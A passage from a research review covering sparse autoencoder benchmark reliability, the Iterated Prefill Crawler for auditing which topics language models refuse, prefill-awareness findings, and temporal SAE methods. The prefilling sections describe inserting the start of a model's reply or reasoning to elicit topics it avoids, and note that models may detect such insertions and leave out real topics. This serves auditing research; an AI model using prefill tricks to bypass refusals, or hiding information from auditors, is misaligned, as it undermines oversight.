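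In one appendix result, SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. This should have raised more concern about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warned against reading much into the result because probes on the random model are less accurate. That objection does not apply to comparisons within one model, the use they designed TPP for.

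### Chanin's audit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, a SAEBench co-author who helped implement its absorption metric, tested the benchmark. He examined six metrics, including sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses only one fault. He advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

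He began by scoring one of Google's SAEs five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 percent of the average score for sae-probes, 4.4 percent for SCR and 39 percent for TPP, with ten latents ablated in SCR and TPP. He estimated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 0.031 on SCR for the difference to be meaningful. That is a large margin compared with the Google SAE's SCR score of 0.17.

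Chanin then repeated the training check on two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, and got a different result from the 2024 paper. With ten latents ablated, which Chanin treats as the standard number, SCR fell during training in both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP rose in all four SAEs. With 20 ablated, as in SAEBench's main results, SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP rose in three of the four SAEs. With 50 or more ablated, TPP fell in all four.

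The two checks had quite different settings:

| | 2024 check | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| Length of training | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Period covered | From the start | After the first 100 million tokens |
| Latents ablated | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| SAEs | Six TopK, six standard | Two BatchTopK, two Matryoshka |

Both results could be right, because SCR may rise quickly and then decline slowly. Most of the rise in 2024 came in the first 20 million tokens, which Chanin's slopes leave out, and the 2024 runs ended long before his did. At the steeper of his two slopes, SCR would fall by about 0.09, three times the smallest meaningful difference, over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. In one of Chanin's controls, a trained SAE scored 0.21 and an SAE with random weights scored about zero, so SCR can distinguish a trained SAE from a useless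 one. But it may mislead a researcher choosing between two good SAEs, which is the main use of a benchmark.

A falling score is a problem only if the SAE is really improving, which nobody can check directly in a language model. Chanin therefore also used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Many features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 34 active features. Because the true directions are known, one can measure how closely an SAE's latents match them.

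Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data and built a perfect one by hand, using the 4,096 most common true features. With ten latents ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the cue, so ablating ten also removes features that the classifier needs.

Among the trained SAEs, SCR did better. With ten latents ablated, its ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by true quality, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. The correlation at ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active, though each of these tests had only five trained SAEs. TPP had almost no correlation with quality at ten latents and a correlation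 of 0.60 at 500, but its score at 500 fell during training. The two tests therefore give conflicting results about which version of TPP is better.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric. It had little noise, rose during training and separated the four SAEs well. In the artificial data, a similar sparse-probing test had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality on concepts the SAEs could be expected to capture. But probing uses only the encoder, the half of the SAE that decides which latents are active. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that every latent put the wrong direction back into the model, the sae-probes score did not change, while SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Anyone who wants to edit a model with an SAE therefore also needs a test like RAVEL, whose combined score was among the more reliable metrics.

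Small improvements are still hard to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the kinds. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, the type of metric SAEBench was meant to improve on.

The audit has limits, most of which Chanin states. The training tests used one language model, and the long runs used one seed per SAE. The artificial data may not resemble a real model's features. Neither Rager nor Karvonen appears to have replied publicly. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (October 2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues tested a new kind of SAE with the 113 probing datasets, RAVEL and SynthSAEBench, and left SCR and TPP out of their main results. Chanin is a co-author, so this is weak evidence that other researchers have followed his advice.

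SAEBench's main finding has support beyond SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL and sparse probing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs best matched the true features of the artificial data despite poor reconstruction.

### Supervised and random baselines

Outscoring other SAEs matters less if a simpler method does the job better. Chanin cites three such results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data was scarce, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering a model's behaviour with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it or adding the average difference between two sets of activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related probing task. Like *MIB*, these comparisons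 supply the concept in advance, so they do not test SAEs as a tool for discovering concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some of their parameters at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). If directions that are mostly random can score this well, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

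However, these baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the network still trains in each of them. In the version that stays close to its starting values, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so training can determine up to 36 percent of its squared length. Chanin's control with random weights throughout did clearly worse than a trained SAE, scoring 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretability. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, also found that automated interpretability scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the evaluation, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable.

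Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent. Their test is harsher than SynthSAEBench because it has about 20 active features in 100 dimensions instead of 34 in 768. Its features are also independent, so there are no general and specific concepts for a Matryoshka SAE to separate. The choice of artificial data can therefore determine which architecture looks best, and nobody yet knows which kind of data is closer to a real language model.

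## What did his later work find about refused topics and about features that follow context?

SAEs are meant to find features that nobody listed in advance. A fixed list can also miss topics that a model refuses to discuss and features that last for many tokens, such as who is speaking. Rager worked on both in 2025. He and his co-authors studied refused topics from the model's answers alone. Ordinary SAEs may miss the longer-lasting features because they process each token separately.

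### Finding refused topics without a list

Safety benchmarks use requests the testers wrote beforehand, so they can't reveal a refusal nobody expected. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues defined refusal discovery as listing every topic a model declines to discuss, without access to its training data. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler (IPC), relies on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. With a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before answering, the auditor writes the start of the thinking instead. This can get a model to list topics it would otherwise avoid.

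The crawler starts from one generic phrase and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a random term from its list, has the model name related sensitive terms, and keeps the first ten.
2. It drops duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent a term's meaning. The researchers set the similarity threshold using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new term and then answer them without prefilling. If at least half end in refusal, the term joins the list and can start another round.

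The third step is essential because the model may make up items, and the prefilled words may steer it towards what the auditor expects. After the crawl, a language model groups the refused terms into topics.

To measure how much the crawler misses, the researchers ran it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public. The 36 topics in that data, grouped into ten categories, served as the reference list. According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results section gives a recall of 0.83 and category counts that add up to 30. Asking the model for its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts, so prefilling made little difference here. Training on a topic does not guarantee that the model refuses it, so the model may not refuse some of the topics the crawler missed.

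The researchers then crawled Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models built on it, DeepSeek-R1-70B and R1-1776. The company Perplexity had fine-tuned R1-1776 to remove Chinese political censorship. All four models refused requests about cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, but they differed on politics. DeepSeek's model refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, while Llama and Claude answered. Asking DeepSeek's model directly did not reveal these refusals, which is the best evidence that prefilling is useful.

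DeepSeek's model often ended its reasoning as soon as it began, which the researchers call thought suppression. In a balanced sample of 300 responses, 96 percent of refusals showed thought suppression, but only 60 percent of the responses that showed it were refusals. If half the sample were refusals, about 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 other answers showed it. The other answers included short replies and longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions.

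Skipping the reasoning is not enough to cause refusal. The model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip. They also found that the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word was 3.4 times as large without reasoning. They took this as evidence that skipping promotes refusal, which holds only if "Sorry" had the higher score. If "Okay" scored higher in both cases, the larger gap would mean that refusal had become less likely.

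R1-1776's refusals depended on numerical precision. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The 8-bit version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but was running the 8-bit version in its public API. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. The case is strong evidence for auditing the version that people use, but weaker evidence for crawling, because the 8-bit model refused to explain the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and an ordinary list of questions would probably have caught that.

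IPC has other limits. A model may consistently refuse a topic without being able to name it as forbidden, as Rager and colleagues note on the project's website. IPC also can't show whether developers trained a refusal deliberately or it generalised from other training. And it needs an API that allows prefilling. At the time, Claude's API allowed this, but those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

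### When models notice the inserted text

Prefilling works best if the model continues the inserted words as though it had written them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell inserted text from their own. They asked harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that it answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice and measured how often the model went back to its usual answer and how often it identified the text as inserted when asked.

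Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged its own text as inserted. The rate was highest for inserted reasoning, and stronger prompting raised it to 95 percent. The model returned to its usual answer in 49 percent of the inserted-reasoning trials. In about half of those cases, it did not identify the text as inserted when asked.

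This matters for IPC because Rager and colleagues crawled Claude in much the same way, by writing the start of its visible reasoning. Since IPC tests for refusal without prefilling, a model that notices the insertion should not add false topics to the results. But the model might leave out real topics, and the auditor would see only a shorter list, so it is safest to treat the number of topics IPC finds as a minimum.

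The size of this effect is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not run a refusal crawl. Some of the detection they measured came from formatting. In one experiment, evaluation software had left hidden tags in the inserted messages, and removing them changed the results substantially. The problem may also extend to open models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own text after post-training. It tests prefill detection on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is closely related to the Llama model that Rager and colleagues crawled.

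### The independence assumption

Rager returned to SAEs in his other 2025 project, *Priors in Time*. He shares first authorship with Ekdeep Singh Lubana of Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, and Sai Sumedh Hindupur of Harvard. Rager summarised the result in a November 2025 post, writing that SAEs do "not really" recover slow concepts in LLMs (canrager.bsky.social, 2025).

The argument of Lubana and colleagues starts from the SAE's training loss, which adds a sparsity penalty λR(zₜ) for each token *t*, where zₜ holds the strengths of the latents. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about which latents are likely before anyone sees the data. Adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities:

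P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

A prior that is a product of one factor per token makes the tokens independent. If a latent for Harry Potter is active on one token, the prior makes it no more likely to be active on the next. The factors are also identical, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as 500 tokens later.

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the researchers found that the number of dimensions needed to describe real activations grows with position in the text, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for only about 22 percent of the variance in a random vector.

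The preprint also describes how an SAE may go wrong by giving different latents to nearly identical activations. Suppose the SAE can use 20 latents per token, but activations in a small region vary in 100 directions. No single set of 20 latents can describe the whole region accurately, so the SAE has to switch between sets.

However, this prior does not prevent an SAE from activating the same latent many times in a row, because the activation at each token already contains information from earlier tokens. The argument shows only that training does not reward continuity. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found some continuity in standard SAEs. After a latent activates, the model's later activations stay aligned with the latent's direction for a while, and more so in continuous documents than in shuffled sentences from different documents.

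### The Temporal Feature Analyzer

Lubana and colleagues proposed the Temporal Feature Analyzer (TFA), which splits each activation xₜ into a predictable part and a novel part, both built from the same dictionary D:

- Reconstruction: x̂ₜ = Dz_pred,t + Dz_new,t
- Predictable part: z_pred,t = attention over the encoded tokens 1 to t − 1, guided by token t
- Novel part: z_new,t = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dz_pred,t))
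- Loss: the average over tokens of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(z_new,t)

The attention step takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' codes (their vectors of latent strengths). An SAE encoder then encodes the remainder, using TopK or BatchTopK as σ. If the context gives (4, 0) and the actual activation is (4, 1), the predictable part is (4, 0) and the novel part is (0, 1). Only the novel part has to be sparse and is assumed to be independent from token to token. The "predictable" part is not quite predicted from earlier tokens alone, because the current token helps choose the weights.

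The researchers trained a TFA and several SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations from a billion tokens. On web text, the TFA and the BatchTopK SAE both explained 79 percent of the variance. The TFA's predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17 percent of the variance by itself, because it changes little from token to token.

They then split the activations into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part with equal energy, and measured how similar each code was to each part. A score of 1 would mean that the code relates tokens to one another in exactly the same way as that part does.

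| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The SAEs capture some of the slowly changing part, which fits Rager's "not really" better than a flat "no". The TFA's high score is partly a result of its design, since an average over earlier tokens usually changes slowly.

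In the other tests, the researchers looked for structure that a reader would recognise. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. In chats, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's. The researchers also compared garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, with clear versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The predictable code related the verb to its subject in almost the same way in both versions, while the SAE codes changed a lot. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct reading. But a code that averages over context might also change little when one word is replaced.

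Only one of these experiments tested whether changing the code changes the model's behaviour. The model read a long list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, so each word was followed by one of its neighbours. From the list alone, it learned to predict which words could come next. The researchers then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word in the graph. This changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words when they used the predictable code. None of the other codes allowed such edits.

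Lubana and colleagues describe the TFA as an example that others should improve on. They acknowledge that the novel parts may not be independent and that they did little tuning. Training was sometimes unstable, especially on Llama, where the novel part could suddenly dominate until they switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deep Llama layer, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers, where the model discards context that is no longer useful. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, where they renamed the method "Temporal SAE".

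### Objections and alternatives

The most serious objection is that the TFA reconstructs activations well by giving up sparsity. When Luo and colleagues trained one on Gemma-2-2B, about 3,700 of its 16,384 entries were active per token, compared with about 20 in the SAEs. The TFA also had 1.1 billion parameters, 15 times as many as an SAE of the same width, yet it explained only 62 percent of the variance, compared with 73 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. With only its 20 largest entries, the TFA explained 29 percent. Its novel part scored 0.78 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.87 for the BatchTopK SAE.

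Luo and colleagues were presenting a competing method, and their settings may not have suited the TFA, which matched the SAEs in the original paper. But even that result compared a dense code with a sparse one. Lubana and colleagues reply that the predictable part is simple in another sense, because its patterns across tokens use few independent directions. That could help someone study the overall structure of a text, but it doesn't make thousands of active entries easier to read.

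Luo and colleagues' own method, the Persistent SAE, adds just one number per latent:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the latent's new activation, hₜ is the running value used for reconstruction, and λ (not the penalty weight above) sets how much carries over from one token to the next. Training chooses λ separately for each latent, so nobody has to pick the slow ones in advance. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95 percent of latents were below about 0.44. Even at 0.44, less than 4 percent of an activation remains after four tokens. This suggests that treating tokens separately loses little for most latents and matters mainly for a small group. The slowest 1 percent tracked the subject of a text well.

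Other researchers keep the code sparse but encourage continuity during training. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla and colleagues, 2025), a different method despite the similar name, reserves some latents for high-level features and trains them to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions whether continuity is the right goal, because latents for concepts often activate at scattered points in a text. It trains on the average activation over a whole passage instead. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces another design, temporal crosscoders, and a set of tests for comparing such methods. The crosscoders beat the conventional and temporal alternatives on both artificial tasks but on only two of the four real ones.
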